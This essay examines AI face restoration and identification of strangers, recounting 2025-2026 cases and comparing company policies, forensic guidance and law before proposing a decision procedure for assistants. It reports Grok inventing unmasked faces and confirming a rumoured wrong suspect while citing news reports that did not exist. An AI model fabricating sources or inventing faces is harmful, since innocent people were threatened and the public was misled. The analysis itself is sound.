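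Police officers and an assistant's users also face different checks when they act on an identification. An officer needs a judge to approve an arrest warrant, and prosecutors can drop a charge. A user can post a neighbour's name within a minute, and the neighbour has no hearing at which to mention a scar or an alibi. But a user can't put anyone in jail without the police, who may investigate properly.

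If an assistant suggests a stranger's name, most users can't check it by comparing faces, and the suggestion may lead them to accept a weaker resemblance. Friends who look at the same two pictures will probably agree for the same reason. Facts that don't depend on the face, such as where the person was when the footage was recorded, are a much better test.

A request to compare two pictures can follow a large search. Suppose a user looks through 2,000 local profiles for someone who resembles the hooded visitor, then uploads the closest one and asks whether it's the same person. If a comparison method wrongly accepts 1 pair in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 2,000 innocent people would pass is about 18%, using the same formula as for the doorbell owner's 50 saved faces. For a single innocent neighbour whom the user suspected for a reason other than resemblance, the chance would be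 0.01%. The assistant receives the same two pictures in both cases, so it can't tell which figure applies unless it knows how the user found the photograph.

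## What happened when invented faces were published

Several news events of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what people do with AI-made faces. Experiments can measure how far such a face is from the real one, but they don't show this. The events are a lopsided sample, because journalists and fact-checkers mostly write about pictures that caused trouble.

### The Charlie Kirk shooting

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI posted two blurry photographs of a "person of interest" on X and asked the public to help identify him. It released more before an arrest, but DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025) reports that only one showed his face from the front, and he was wearing a cap and sunglasses.

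*Internet detectives are misusing AI to find Charlie Kirk's alleged shooter* (Peters, 2025) reports that X users replied almost immediately with "enhanced" versions of the photographs, some apparently from Grok and others from tools like ChatGPT. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that when users asked Grok to enhance the photographs, the results showed a different person. Grok also replaced the flag and eagle on the man's shirt with a white patch of random shapes. When one user asked for better quality, the man in the resulting image looked like Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

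The same day, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, posted one of these pictures on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". The picture had a Grok watermark. It also showed a watch that appears in none of the FBI's photographs, according to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. People shared the post more than 1,000 times. *Computer, Enhance*, in the newsletter The Present Age, cites a local television report that the sheriff himself had posted the picture, hoping to help.

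The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be "AI enhanced", which could distort the glasses and shirt and make skin look waxy. It refused to delete the post, saying government agencies shouldn't delete what they publish. The note left out the most important problem, that the face might not be the suspect's.

On 12 September the authorities released a mugshot of Tyler Robinson, a 22-year-old from Utah whom they accuse of the shooting. Users of TikTok and X compared it with the altered pictures and decided that the police had the wrong man. One TikTok user said the mouth, chin, nose and lips were different. CBS News found an enhanced picture in which the man looked much older than 22. Fact-checkers explained the mistake within days, and DW made a similar fake with ChatGPT to show how easy it was. None of them measured how many people had believed the altered face or changed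 their minds.

### A wrong name that came from a rumour

In a separate failure, Grok also named the wrong man in writing. CBS News found 10 Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before the authorities named Robinson. *Computer, Enhance* describes these posts as 10 generated faces, but CBS News lists the altered photographs separately.

In one case the name came from a rumour on X. PolitiFact reports that a post with more than 992,000 views claimed Fox News had named a particular member of the Utah Democratic Party as the attacker. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it confirmed the name and cited "verified reports" from CNN, the New York Times and Fox News. None of them had reported this, according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025). The man was a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto and was there at the time.

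The rumour already contained the name, so Grok didn't need to recognise a face to make this mistake. It also supported the identification by adding that a photograph appeared to show the man at the scene. A rule that only forbids an assistant from naming people from their faces might not prevent this, since the user supplies the name and asks for confirmation.

### The Renee Good shooting

On 7 January 2026, an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders' videos showed him with a mask over the lower half of his face. Within hours, users on X were asking Grok to remove the mask, and Grok filled in a face.

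*Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions of the AI-generated picture. In one, the agent was smiling, and in another, he had both hands on his phone instead of one. According to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026), a single post of such a picture could get over a million views. One Facebook user shared the invented face and asked people to identify the man and call the Minneapolis police.

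The same day, people began to call the ICE agent Steve Grove. *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (Thompson, 2026) reproduces a Facebook post from 7 January that paired the name with an AI-made face and told readers to demand his prosecution. At least two men with that name had nothing to do with the shooting.

Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke the next morning to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations. He had never been to Minnesota, and he pointed out that he has 20 inches of hair. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) reports threats against him and his family. Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal.

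The other Steve Grove is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. One post proposed finding "his address and whole history", and thousands of other posts attacked him.

On 8 January his newspaper, the Star Tribune, identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, helped by court records of an earlier incident in which a driver had dragged him. Hillis describes people accusing the paper of covering up the truth even after other news organisations had named Ross, and calls for a boycott continued after the paper published a denial.

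### Whether the picture led to the two men

Thompson and NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* both said at the time that it was unclear how people arrived at the name, and it still is. There are two main explanations.

The picture may have come first, with someone putting the invented face through a face search that returned the gun shop owner. The publisher then came under attack because he shares the owner's name. Gizmodo wrote that people appeared to be running the fakes through face recognition and getting false matches. Renée DiResta, a disinformation expert, told the publisher that people had probably run an invented face through reverse image search tools, which returned the name. Her explanation is an informed guess, since she doesn't seem to have traced the first post.

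Or the name may have come first. The publisher is well known in Minneapolis, and Gizmodo suggests that the claim may have started with his name. People who then looked for a Steve Grove could have found the man in Missouri.

Tuquero notes that the gun shop owner looks like the AI-made face. This is the best evidence that the picture came before the name, because one would expect a face search to find someone who looks like the picture. If the name came first, the resemblance would be partly luck, though less than it seems, because people looking through men called Steve Grove would settle on the one who best fitted the picture.

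Suppose both explanations were equally likely to begin with, and that the chance of such a resemblance is 90% if the picture came first and 30% if the name did (invented figures). The probability that the picture came first is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

The picture probably led people to the gun shop owner, but this is far from certain. The resemblance is also only a fact-checker's impression, formed after the accusations had spread.

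The evidence that the image led people to accuse the publisher is weaker. None of these reports mentions a resemblance between him and the invented face, so people probably accused him because of his name. Cooper and Farid, whose experiment on unmasking followed this case, state as fact that the image led to his misidentification, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Even if the rumour was older, the image may have made the accusation more convincing by giving readers a face to go with the name.

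Someone could test the first explanation by finding the earliest posts that used the name, or by running the original fakes through the search tools available that day.

### Police sketches in Goodyear

Police in Goodyear, Arizona, published suspects' faces that were labelled as AI-made. The first, in April 2025, showed a man suspected of grabbing a student, who escaped. The second, in November, showed a man suspected of firing a gun.

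Officer Mike Bonasera, the department's sketch artist, interviews the witness and draws the face by hand. ChatGPT then turns the drawing into something like a photograph, and the witness asks for changes. Bonasera says in Clark's *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches* that he makes the man older or the chin wider until the witness says "that's the guy". The man in the November picture looks surprised because the witness kept mentioning that expression.

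The department mainly argues that people pay attention to these pictures. Bonasera told the Washington Post that most people ignore a pencil drawing. He said the April picture brought in many tips, and Police1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches* (2025) quotes him calling the response "overwhelming for our detectives." But *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI* (McFarland, 2025) reported a "few leads" within days of the picture's release. The department treats the pictures as a way to generate leads, not as grounds for an arrest.

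Bonasera had first tried the method on old sketches of people the police had since identified, and he thought the results looked very much like them. The county attorney's office then approved its use in new cases. His test was weak because he apparently judged the likeness himself, knowing who the suspects were. The news reports don't give a count of successes and failures, or mention any check on whether the AI version looked more like the suspect than the drawing did. In a fairer test, people who had never seen the suspects would try to pick them out from a set of similar faces, half using the drawings and half using the AI versions.

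Neither picture had led to an arrest when Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts* reported on them in December 2025, and no later arrest seems to have made the news. Two cases are weak evidence about the method. If an ordinary sketch led to an arrest in 20% of cases (an invented figure), two sketches would both fail 64% of the time. Bonasera draws at most about seven sketches in a typical year, according to Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated ‘Mugshots’ to Sketch Crime Suspects*, so the department would need years to find out whether the AI versions do better.

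More tips don't necessarily help an investigation. Callers respond to the whole face, including whatever ChatGPT added to the drawing. If the number of calls rises tenfold but the number of useful ones stays the same, detectives have ten times as much to check, and police visit more innocent people.

The chief objection is that a realistic face suggests more certainty than the police have. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told Phoenix New Times that an advantage of a sketch is that it is "sketchy", which may be the best a witness's memory can offer. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU was more worried about pictures with half a dozen subtle errors, which people are unlikely to notice, than about pictures that are obviously wrong. Bonasera acknowledges the concern about certainty. Both pictures came with a notice that they were AI-generated and did not "depict a real person".

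Having the witness approve the picture helps, because she can reject details that conflict with her memory. But she may accept a plausible nose she doesn't remember, and the composite experiments give some reason to worry about her accuracy in a later lineup.

Phoenix New Times also noticed that the man in the April picture looked strikingly like an AI-made action figure of Bonasera that the department had posted the day before. This could be a coincidence, since both were men with moustaches, or the image model may tend to give such men similar faces. In that case, some of the features the public was looking for came from the model, not the witness.

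### A phone that looked like a gun

Enhancement can also change what a person seems to be doing. On 24 January 2026, Border Patrol agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis. The government said he had approached them with a handgun. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, examined an altered still that seemed to show him holding a gun. Videos from several angles show a phone in his hand, and the agents took his gun from his belt only later.

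Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) reports that the video was blurry at the moment in question, and that an enhanced frame showed a kneeling agent with no head and someone's leg merged with a gun on the ground. Senator Dick Durbin displayed an altered still of the shooting on the Senate floor while demanding accountability from the Trump administration. His office told AFP that staff hadn't realised the image had been "slightly edited". Some social media users took the object in Pretti's hand for a weapon, which supported the opposite conclusion to Durbin's.

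If a homeowner asks for a sharper doorbell still, the sharpened image could likewise show the visitor's phone as a weapon, and checking only the face would miss that error.

### How the pictures lost their labels

The invented faces appeared within hours in both the Kirk and the Good cases, and a real face or name followed about a day later. Until then, people who wanted to know what the man looked like had little to compare the fakes with.

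Some of the people who made the pictures said that they had used AI. *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting* (Duke, 2026) shows an X post whose author wrote that Grok had removed the mask. Another X user presented a version of the same face as the agent's real one and asked whether anyone had seen him. A caption is lost when someone saves the picture and uploads it again, because it is attached only to the post.

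A mark inside the picture lasts longer, but people have to notice it and know what it means. The sheriff's office in Utah posted its picture with the Grok watermark visible. Some of the Kirk fakes had a FOX 13 News watermark instead, presumably because someone had given an AI tool that station's copy of the photograph. The station had nothing to do with the fakes, but its watermark made them look like news photographs.

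Others presented AI-made material as official. Lead Stories (2025) traced a sharp video of the Kirk suspect to an X post framed as breaking news from the FBI. The poster admitted making the video with generative AI tools.

News organisations can lose track of a picture's origin too. The cable channel MS NOW broadcast a portrait of Pretti in which AI had broadened his shoulders and made his nose less prominent. The channel had taken the picture from the internet without knowing it had been edited, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026).

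Asking an assistant whether an image is real doesn't reliably help. When Gizmodo asked Gemini about one of the unmasked faces from Minneapolis, Gemini described the image as probably a real photograph. Gemini did detect the altered still of Pretti, because it contained the invisible watermark that Google's tools add.

### Accusing one man and doubting another

In two cases, people treated an invented face as a photograph of the culprit. In Minneapolis they accused a man who looked like the invented face, and after the Kirk shooting they doubted an arrest because the suspect didn't look like the invented face in that case.

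The doubters' mistake is less obvious, because a mismatch with a real photograph can be good evidence of innocence. A mismatch with an AI-made face is much weaker, since such faces often fail to resemble the right person. Suppose an invented face looks like the real culprit 40% of the time and like any given innocent man 2% of the time. A mismatch then has a probability of 60% if the police have the right man and 98% if they don't. If the other evidence makes it 95% likely that he is the culprit, the mismatch lowers this only slightly:

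(0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 92%

All of these figures are invented, but the effect will be small whenever the reconstruction is unreliable.

The investigation can suffer as well. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief in California, told FOX 13 News that fake pictures waste investigators' time. He also thought that someone who recognised the real suspect might not call if a different-looking fake had spread further than the real picture. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have documented a case, and a person who stayed silent for this reason would be unlikely to come to anyone's attention.

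### False accusations without AI

Genuine pictures also lead people to accuse the wrong person. During the search for the gunman who killed two students at Brown University in December 2025, officials warned that AI-enhanced versions of their footage could cause misidentifications (McCarthy, 2025, *Misinformation complicated Brown University shooting probe*). The most damaging accusation came from an unaltered police image. Social media users put it beside photographs of a Palestinian student and claimed that the two men had the same build and walk. The student received death threats. The police later identified a different man, after someone passed a Reddit post to a tip line (Cercone, 2025, *Brown University shooting*).

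Something similar happened after the kidnapping of Nancy Guthrie in Arizona in February 2026. The FBI released doorbell footage of a man in a ski mask, and an X user had Grok invent the face underneath, calling the result "Better than nothing". But strangers decided that a local schoolteacher was the kidnapper because he played in a band with Guthrie's son-in-law, had a decades-old criminal record, and had eyes that looked right to them, rather than because of the invented face. Newser's *Teacher Vilified by Online Sherlocks in Guthrie Case* (2026) describes people livestreaming his house and posting his address, but doesn't mention an AI-made picture.

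Some false accusations would have happened without an invented face, so an assistant that refuses to invent one won't prevent them all. But an invented face adds to the risk because it gives people features to compare that weren't in the footage. The ski mask hid the man's nose and chin, so from the footage alone, nobody could have accused the teacher because his looked similar.

In none of these cases is a generated face known to have led police to the right person. Goodyear's tips are the closest thing to a benefit. Successes may be harder to find, because fact-checkers will not hear about someone who sharpens a doorbell still, recognises the courier and gets a parcel back.

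The clearest correction came in a case where the truth was easy to check. In September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph of a recovered bass guitar, which they described as a Fender worth $4,299. A staff member had used AI to improve a blurry shot, and the altered image showed the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Commenters objected that a Squier bass was worth only about $600, and the manager of the music store confirmed that the real one was a Fender, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026). The police deleted the post after a broadcaster asked about it. Anyone who knew guitars could see that the logo didn't fit the price, but people who see a stranger's face with the wrong nose have no similar mismatch to notice.

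## Choosing whether to refuse, help in part or help in full

An assistant has to decide whether to refuse, help in part or help in full before creating a picture of a stranger's face, because few people can tell afterwards that a feature such as the nose is wrong. The large AI companies publish rules that bear on this choice, but they seem to have written most of them for other problems, such as face databases and sexual deepfakes.

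### What the company rules cover

Usage policies govern what customers may do with a product. The main ones here are Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead covers how the model itself should respond. A usage policy that bans doxing (publishing someone's private details) puts the duty on the user and leaves open whether the assistant should supply the name.

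| Company | Naming a person from a face | Altering a picture of a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude refuses. Users may not use it for face recognition without consent | Claude can't edit pictures |
| OpenAI | No face databases without consent, but no rule on a single photograph | No use of a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity |
| Google | No use of biometrics without the consent that the law requires | No impersonation meant to deceive |
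| SpaceXSI | No specific rule, though it bans stalking and doxing | No sexualised edits, "false light" or fabricated evidence |

Anthropic has the strictest rule on naming. Its developer guide, *Vision*, describes Claude as refusing to name people in images and makes no exception for famous ones. Anthropic's usage policy also forbids using Claude to make or suggest criminal justice decisions, including whether to investigate someone. The policy exempts journalism, but only if the work doesn't serve a banned purpose, so a reporter who wants to identify someone can't be sure the exemption applies.

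OpenAI leaves more to judgement. Its October 2025 Model Spec tells the model not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online, and to treat public figures more openly. That version doesn't mention faces. The model might treat the name of a visitor on a porch as private but the name of a mayor at a press conference as public. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention clearer guidance on false premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both seem relevant when a user assumes that software can recover the visitor's face.

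Google's rule on biometrics depends on local law, so the same request could break it in one country but not another. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list six kinds of output to avoid, and naming a stranger isn't among them. The closest is a factual error that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. A false accusation could do that, although Google's examples are bad medical information and false disaster alerts.

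### Where the rules are silent on restoration

None of these policies mentions restoring a degraded face, and their general clauses fit the problem badly. OpenAI restricts the use of someone's likeness, but if a user has an agent's mask removed, as the Minneapolis user did with Grok, a face that doesn't look like the agent arguably isn't his likeness. SpaceXSI's ban on portraying people in a false light fits the gun shop owner's case better, but only once somebody has connected the picture to him. A user who asks to have the mask removed out of curiosity doesn't clearly break either rule.

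Google's product page *Reimagine your photos with a prompt* suggests that users "Restore a photo". Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* warns them not to violate other people's privacy and to use discretion before relying on the result. That is reasonable advice for a family portrait, but to use discretion with a still from a doorbell camera, the user would already have to know why the restored face might be wrong.

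Rules based on consent have the opposite weakness. A July 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* bars users from editing pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this forbids brightening the doorbell still, since the visitor is unknown and can't consent, and repairing a portrait of a grandmother who has died. For videos made from photographs of friends and family, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* requires users to attest that the people in them agreed, which a doorbell owner couldn't honestly do for an unknown visitor.

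The Model Spec's passage on sensitive material that users supply themselves is a better starting point. Under it, the model may translate, summarise or reformat the material, but should use only what the user provided and not infer missing parts. OpenAI didn't write the passage for faces, but if applied to them, it would allow brightening, cropping and frame averaging, and rule out generative restoration and unmasking.

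A company can also block one kind of edit by technical means. In January 2026, a week after the Renee Good shooting, xAI stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in bikinis and other revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The block evidently didn't cover removing masks, because Grok invented a face for the man in the Guthrie footage the following month.

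### Forensic guidance, a court ruling and biometric law

Forensic examiners have more specific guidance. The January 2026 document that NIST hosts urges "extreme caution" when searching a face database with an AI-enhanced picture, but doesn't forbid it. If the search returns a candidate, the reviewer must compare the candidate with the original picture, not the AI-enhanced one.

In one example from the document of what can go wrong, a search with an untouched security camera image returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. A search with an AI-sharpened version of the image didn't return that person. The software had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes.

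Judging the match against the original footage keeps details the software invented from counting as evidence, but it can't undo their effect on the search. If the software gives the restored face a narrow nose, the candidates will tend to have narrow noses. The reviewer can't make out the nose in the original, so most of these candidates may seem to fit. The check can rule out someone with the wrong hairline, but passing it is only weak evidence that a candidate is the person in the footage.

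An American court faced a similar problem in *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024). Joshua Puloka was accused of killing three people outside a bar near Seattle, and his lawyers wanted to show the jury a phone video of the shooting that an expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. The expert didn't know what videos the developers had used to train the software. Washington allows new scientific evidence only if experts in the field generally accept the method behind it. The judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts didn't generally accept this method and because the video could confuse the jury.

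The ruling comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned how a shooting unfolded rather than who was in the footage. But it went against a defendant, so it didn't only protect accused people. Anyone who hopes to use a doorbell clip as evidence should keep the original file.

Biometric laws mostly regulate identification. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and lets people sue. Texas also requires consent, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats biometric data as especially sensitive when a company uses it to identify someone, so the company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the indiscriminate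 scraping of faces from the internet or security footage to build recognition databases.

Laws that require consent for biometric data were part of the reason OpenAI said in 2023 that it wasn't ready to release face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. Describing a jacket carries little risk under these laws. If an assistant compares two faces, lawyers could argue about whether the numbers inside a language model amount to a face scan. Inventing a face without trying to identify anyone probably falls outside most of these laws. If others then accuse an innocent person, that person may be able to sue for defamation, but only after the accusation has spread.

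### The case for a flat refusal

The simplest rule would have the assistant refuse every request to name a stranger or sharpen a stranger's face. Users would soon learn what to expect, and a persuasive story wouldn't change the answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues more generally that a specific rule can be more predictable than judging every case afresh, because an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its output. In OpenAI's terms, a flat refusal would be a hard rule, which no user can override, rather than a default, which users can change.

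The assistant also can't check what users say about themselves. Suppose a user asks whether a woman in a photograph from a shelter is her missing sister. She may be telling the truth, or she may be the person the woman fled from. To use invented figures, suppose 990 of every 1,000 users with this story are honest and 10 are not. Refusing them all is better if exposing a woman in hiding does more than 99 times as much harm as answering an honest user does good. The ratio could be that high, because the woman could be killed and an honest user may have other ways to search.

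The decision also affects the person in the picture, who has no part in the conversation. Unlike the user, who can explain, object and rephrase the request, the visitor on the porch doesn't know that someone is asking.

A flat rule that only forbids naming people is easy to get around. A user can upload photographs of five neighbours and ask which one looks most like the visitor in the footage. Another can supply a name and ask the assistant to confirm it, as X users did after the Kirk shooting. To prevent this, the rule would also have to forbid comparisons and confirmations, and each addition would block more harmless requests.

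### The case against a flat refusal

The harm done by refusing is easy to overlook, because nobody sees the good that people would have done with the help. Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, made this argument in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* when the company relaxed its image rules in March 2025. Jang's summary, quoted by Willison (2025), describes a move away from "blanket refusals" towards preventing real-world harm. The argument is stronger for creative pictures than for identifying strangers, because a bad cartoon mostly affects the person who asked for it, while a wrong name affects somebody else.

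Blind people have perhaps the best claim to an exception. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023) describes a pilot with nearly 200 blind and low-vision users of Be My Eyes, an app that described their photographs. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reports that one blind user was disappointed when the app began to obscure faces for privacy reasons. He felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

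A sighted person at a party recognises friends and celebrities, but not strangers. An app could give a blind user part of that ability through a list of saved faces, like the one Ring offers. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* describes a similar feature in Google Photos, with shortcuts to the faces in a user's own library that appear only if the user has turned on face grouping. A saved list won't help with celebrities, or with a new colleague whose picture the user doesn't have. But an app can describe a person's beard, glasses and smile without naming them, so obscuring faces altogether goes further than privacy requires.

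Family photographs are an easier case because a restored face may be wrong, but the error won't lead to an accusation against the ancestor. BYU-Idaho's *New AI Image Models & Some Caution* (2025) recommends AI for repairing scratched and faded pictures of ancestors, including parts that are missing. The main risk is that the family comes to remember the invented face, and keeping the original beside the restored copy reduces that risk. Identity can still be in question. If two cousins disagree about whether a boy in a photograph is Uncle Tom, sharpening his face could lead them to settle the disagreement using details the software made up.

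Journalists and citizens sometimes have good reason to identify an official, such as an agent who has shot someone. This is a serious argument against refusing all help, but a weak argument for generating an unmasked face. The Minnesota Star Tribune identified the agent in Minneapolis with the help of court records, while the faces that AI invented only added to the confusion. An assistant could instead help a reporter search public records or read a badge number.

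People looking for missing relatives may lose valuable time if an assistant refuses to help. The assistant can decline to identify the woman in the shelter photograph and still help the user write a message for the shelter to pass on. The woman can then decide whether to reply. This gives an honest user a chance of reaching her sister without exposing a woman who is in hiding.

### When refused users go elsewhere

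A user who gets a refusal may try another tool. minimaxir (2025), a blogger, found Gemini less strict about privacy and then tested how well models from six companies could identify public figures. Newer models have replaced those, but users can still try several.

Whether this is a good reason to help depends on two quantities. Let *f* be the share of refused users who go to a careless tool, and let *r* be the harm that careful help does, as a fraction of the harm the careless tool does. Helping 100 users carefully does 100*r* units of harm, and refusing them does 100*f*. Refusing is therefore less harmful if

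*f* < *r*

If careful help does 60% as much harm as the careless tool, refusing is better unless more than 60% of refused users turn to that tool. Nobody seems to have measured either percentage for requests about faces.

The value of *r* is probably close to 1 for unmasking, because the assistant's picture would be as wrong as the careless tool's, and any warnings would be lost when it was reposted. It is likely much lower for a careful description of the still. The risk of losing users to other tools is therefore a weak reason to unmask a suspect, but a good reason to offer descriptions and brightening.

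Some people would reject this calculation because they think an assistant is responsible for the harm it does but not for what other tools do afterwards. On that view, *f* doesn't matter, but both views favour refusing to unmask and helping with the rest.

### Why better models answer only one objection

The two main reasons for refusing to name a stranger are that the name may be wrong and that it may be right. They diverge as models improve. Let *q* be the probability that a name is correct, *W* the harm of a wrong name and *E* the harm of exposing the right person. The expected harm of giving a name is

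(1 − *q*)*W* + *qE*

The table sets *W* at 100 and compares two visitors. Exposure does little harm to a courier (*E* = 10) but great harm to a woman hiding from a former partner (*E* = 500). All the values are invented.

| Chance that the name is correct | Expected harm, courier | Expected harm, woman in hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 300 |
| 90% | 19 | 460 |
| 99% | 11 | 496 |

Greater accuracy reduces harm only when a wrong name would do more harm than a right one. It therefore makes naming the courier much safer but naming the woman more dangerous, and an assistant usually can't tell which of these visitors the footage shows.

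Accuracy is also harder to improve for restoration than for naming. A better model can learn more faces or make better use of the recorded detail, but it can't recover detail the camera never captured, and its mistakes may become more believable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* warns that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes.

It makes sense for an assistant's rule to cover privacy and error in separate clauses. The privacy clause would cover naming private people and would apply however good the models became. The error clause would cover faces that a model invents when restoring an image, even when privacy hardly matters. For example, a user might ask whether she is the woman in a blurred concert photograph. If she is, she has consented, but a restored face could still mislead her.

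### A decision procedure

An assistant can work through six questions, and the first two decide most cases.

1. What is the user asking for? "Enhance this" may mean brightening. If so, the assistant should use conventional processing, or explain how to do it, and not send the picture to a generative tool.

2. Is the person's identity an open question? If everyone already knows who is in the picture, a mistake in the face is mostly cosmetic. If someone may use the result to work out who it is, the assistant should neither restore nor unmask the face.

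3. What does the picture support? The assistant should look at the face itself, because a large picture may contain a tiny one. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes with low-quality pictures and with images under 200 pixels. Cropping the doorbell still to the visitor's face could easily produce one. Claude also uses only the first frame of an animation, so a user who uploads the clip as a GIF loses the other frames.

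4. Who could get hurt? That includes the person in the picture, people who resemble that person, and witnesses whose memory a wrong face could change. A suspected crime raises the stakes for all of them.

5. Can someone repost the output? A picture can spread without its caption. A sentence such as "the lower half of the face isn't visible" is harder to mistake for evidence.

6. What useful help remains? There is nearly always some. The assistant can describe the still, explain how to save the original clip, or suggest asking the neighbours whether they were expecting someone.

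The user asks for the hooded visitor's name, but his identity is unknown, so the assistant declines to name him or redraw his face. It can describe his jacket and rucksack from the picture. If the still is only dark, brightening it may reveal more. If a parcel is missing, the courier company's delivery record may be more useful than the picture.

### Eight requests

The table applies the procedure to eight requests. Where two answers are reasonable, it gives both.

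| Request | Is identity open? | Answer | Help that remains, or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmask a suspect in a news photograph | Yes | Refuse | Describe what is visible and give the official tip line |
| Restore a grandmother's portrait | No | Help in full | Keep the original and mention that some detail is invented |
| Compare a still with a mugshot | Yes | Either list visible differences without a verdict, or decline | Suggest evidence unrelated to the face |
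| Brighten a doorbell clip | Yes | Help in full with conventional processing | Work on a copy and add no detail |
| Describe clothing for a police report | Yes | Help in full | Separate what is visible from what is a guess |
| Restore a face so that an investigator can search a database | Yes | Either refuse, or allow it in an approved system as a source of leads | Judge any candidate against the original |
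| Tell a blind user who is in a party photograph | Usually | Help in part | Describe people, read name tags and use faces the user has saved. Opinions differ on celebrities |
| Tell a reporter who a masked official is | Yes | Help in part | Read badges and insignia and help with public records |

The assistant should help in full with the clothing request even though the visitor's identity is unknown, because the user doesn't need the assistant to supply a face and the police can investigate. Brightening the clip carries some privacy risk, since it can help someone recognise the visitor, but the user already has the clip and any phone can brighten it.

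#### The mugshot

One argument for listing differences is that the user already has both pictures, and one reliable difference may clear an innocent man. In the Jacksonville Beach case, the visible scar on Robert Dillon's forehead could have cleared him. The argument against is that users will treat any list as a verdict, especially if it includes similarities, and an earlier verdict influences how alike two faces seem.

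How much the assistant helps should depend on the quality of the still. If the still is clear enough to show a scar or the shape of an ear, the assistant can mention a difference in that feature between the two pictures being compared. It should avoid listing shared features, because no number of them proves that the pictures show the same person. If the face is only a few dozen pixels wide, even the differences may come from blur or shadow, so it is better to decline.

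#### The investigator

A user in an ordinary chat can't prove that she is a detective, and the AI companies' rules would probably stop her even if she could. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for law enforcement uses. Anthropic prohibits face recognition in law enforcement investigations, though it may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain governments.

It is harder to decide whether an approved police system should allow restoration. Supporters can argue that trained reviewers are accountable for their decisions, that some crimes are urgent, and that forensic guidance permits restoration with caution. Opponents can reply that police have treated leads as proof before, despite written policies. The tests on real footage somewhat support the opponents, because restoration changed recognition only slightly, so an investigator probably loses little by searching with the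 original picture first.

#### Famous people and officials

Naming a president in a clear press photograph harms nobody's privacy, and it would help a blind reader. But someone has to decide who is famous enough to be named. Jang explains that OpenAI avoided that decision in its rules for generating pictures of public figures by letting anyone opt out. An opt-out list works less well for naming people, because the software would have to recognise a face before it could check whether that person had opted out.

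Degraded footage is another reason for caution, because a model that has learned mostly famous faces can only offer famous names. OpenAI's 2023 system could recognise the company's chief executive in photographs but not its other employees, according to Deccan Herald. If such a system names a hooded stranger on a porch, it has most likely matched him to a celebrity who looks a bit like him. An assistant could reasonably name public figures in clear pictures of public events but decline to name anyone in doorbell footage.

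### Assistants that can act

An assistant with web access could upload the still to a face search site, look through the neighbours' profiles or fill in a police tip form. It should do none of these things unasked. Even when the user asks, it should decline to run a face search on a private stranger, for the same reasons that it declines to give a name. Uploading the face also gives a stranger's picture to another company, and the assistant can't take it back.

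OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model to enforce law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. The model must also stay within the tasks the user has agreed to, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. Anthropic applies its usage policy to agents too, and holds the people who build or deploy them responsible for what the agents do through browsers and other tools.

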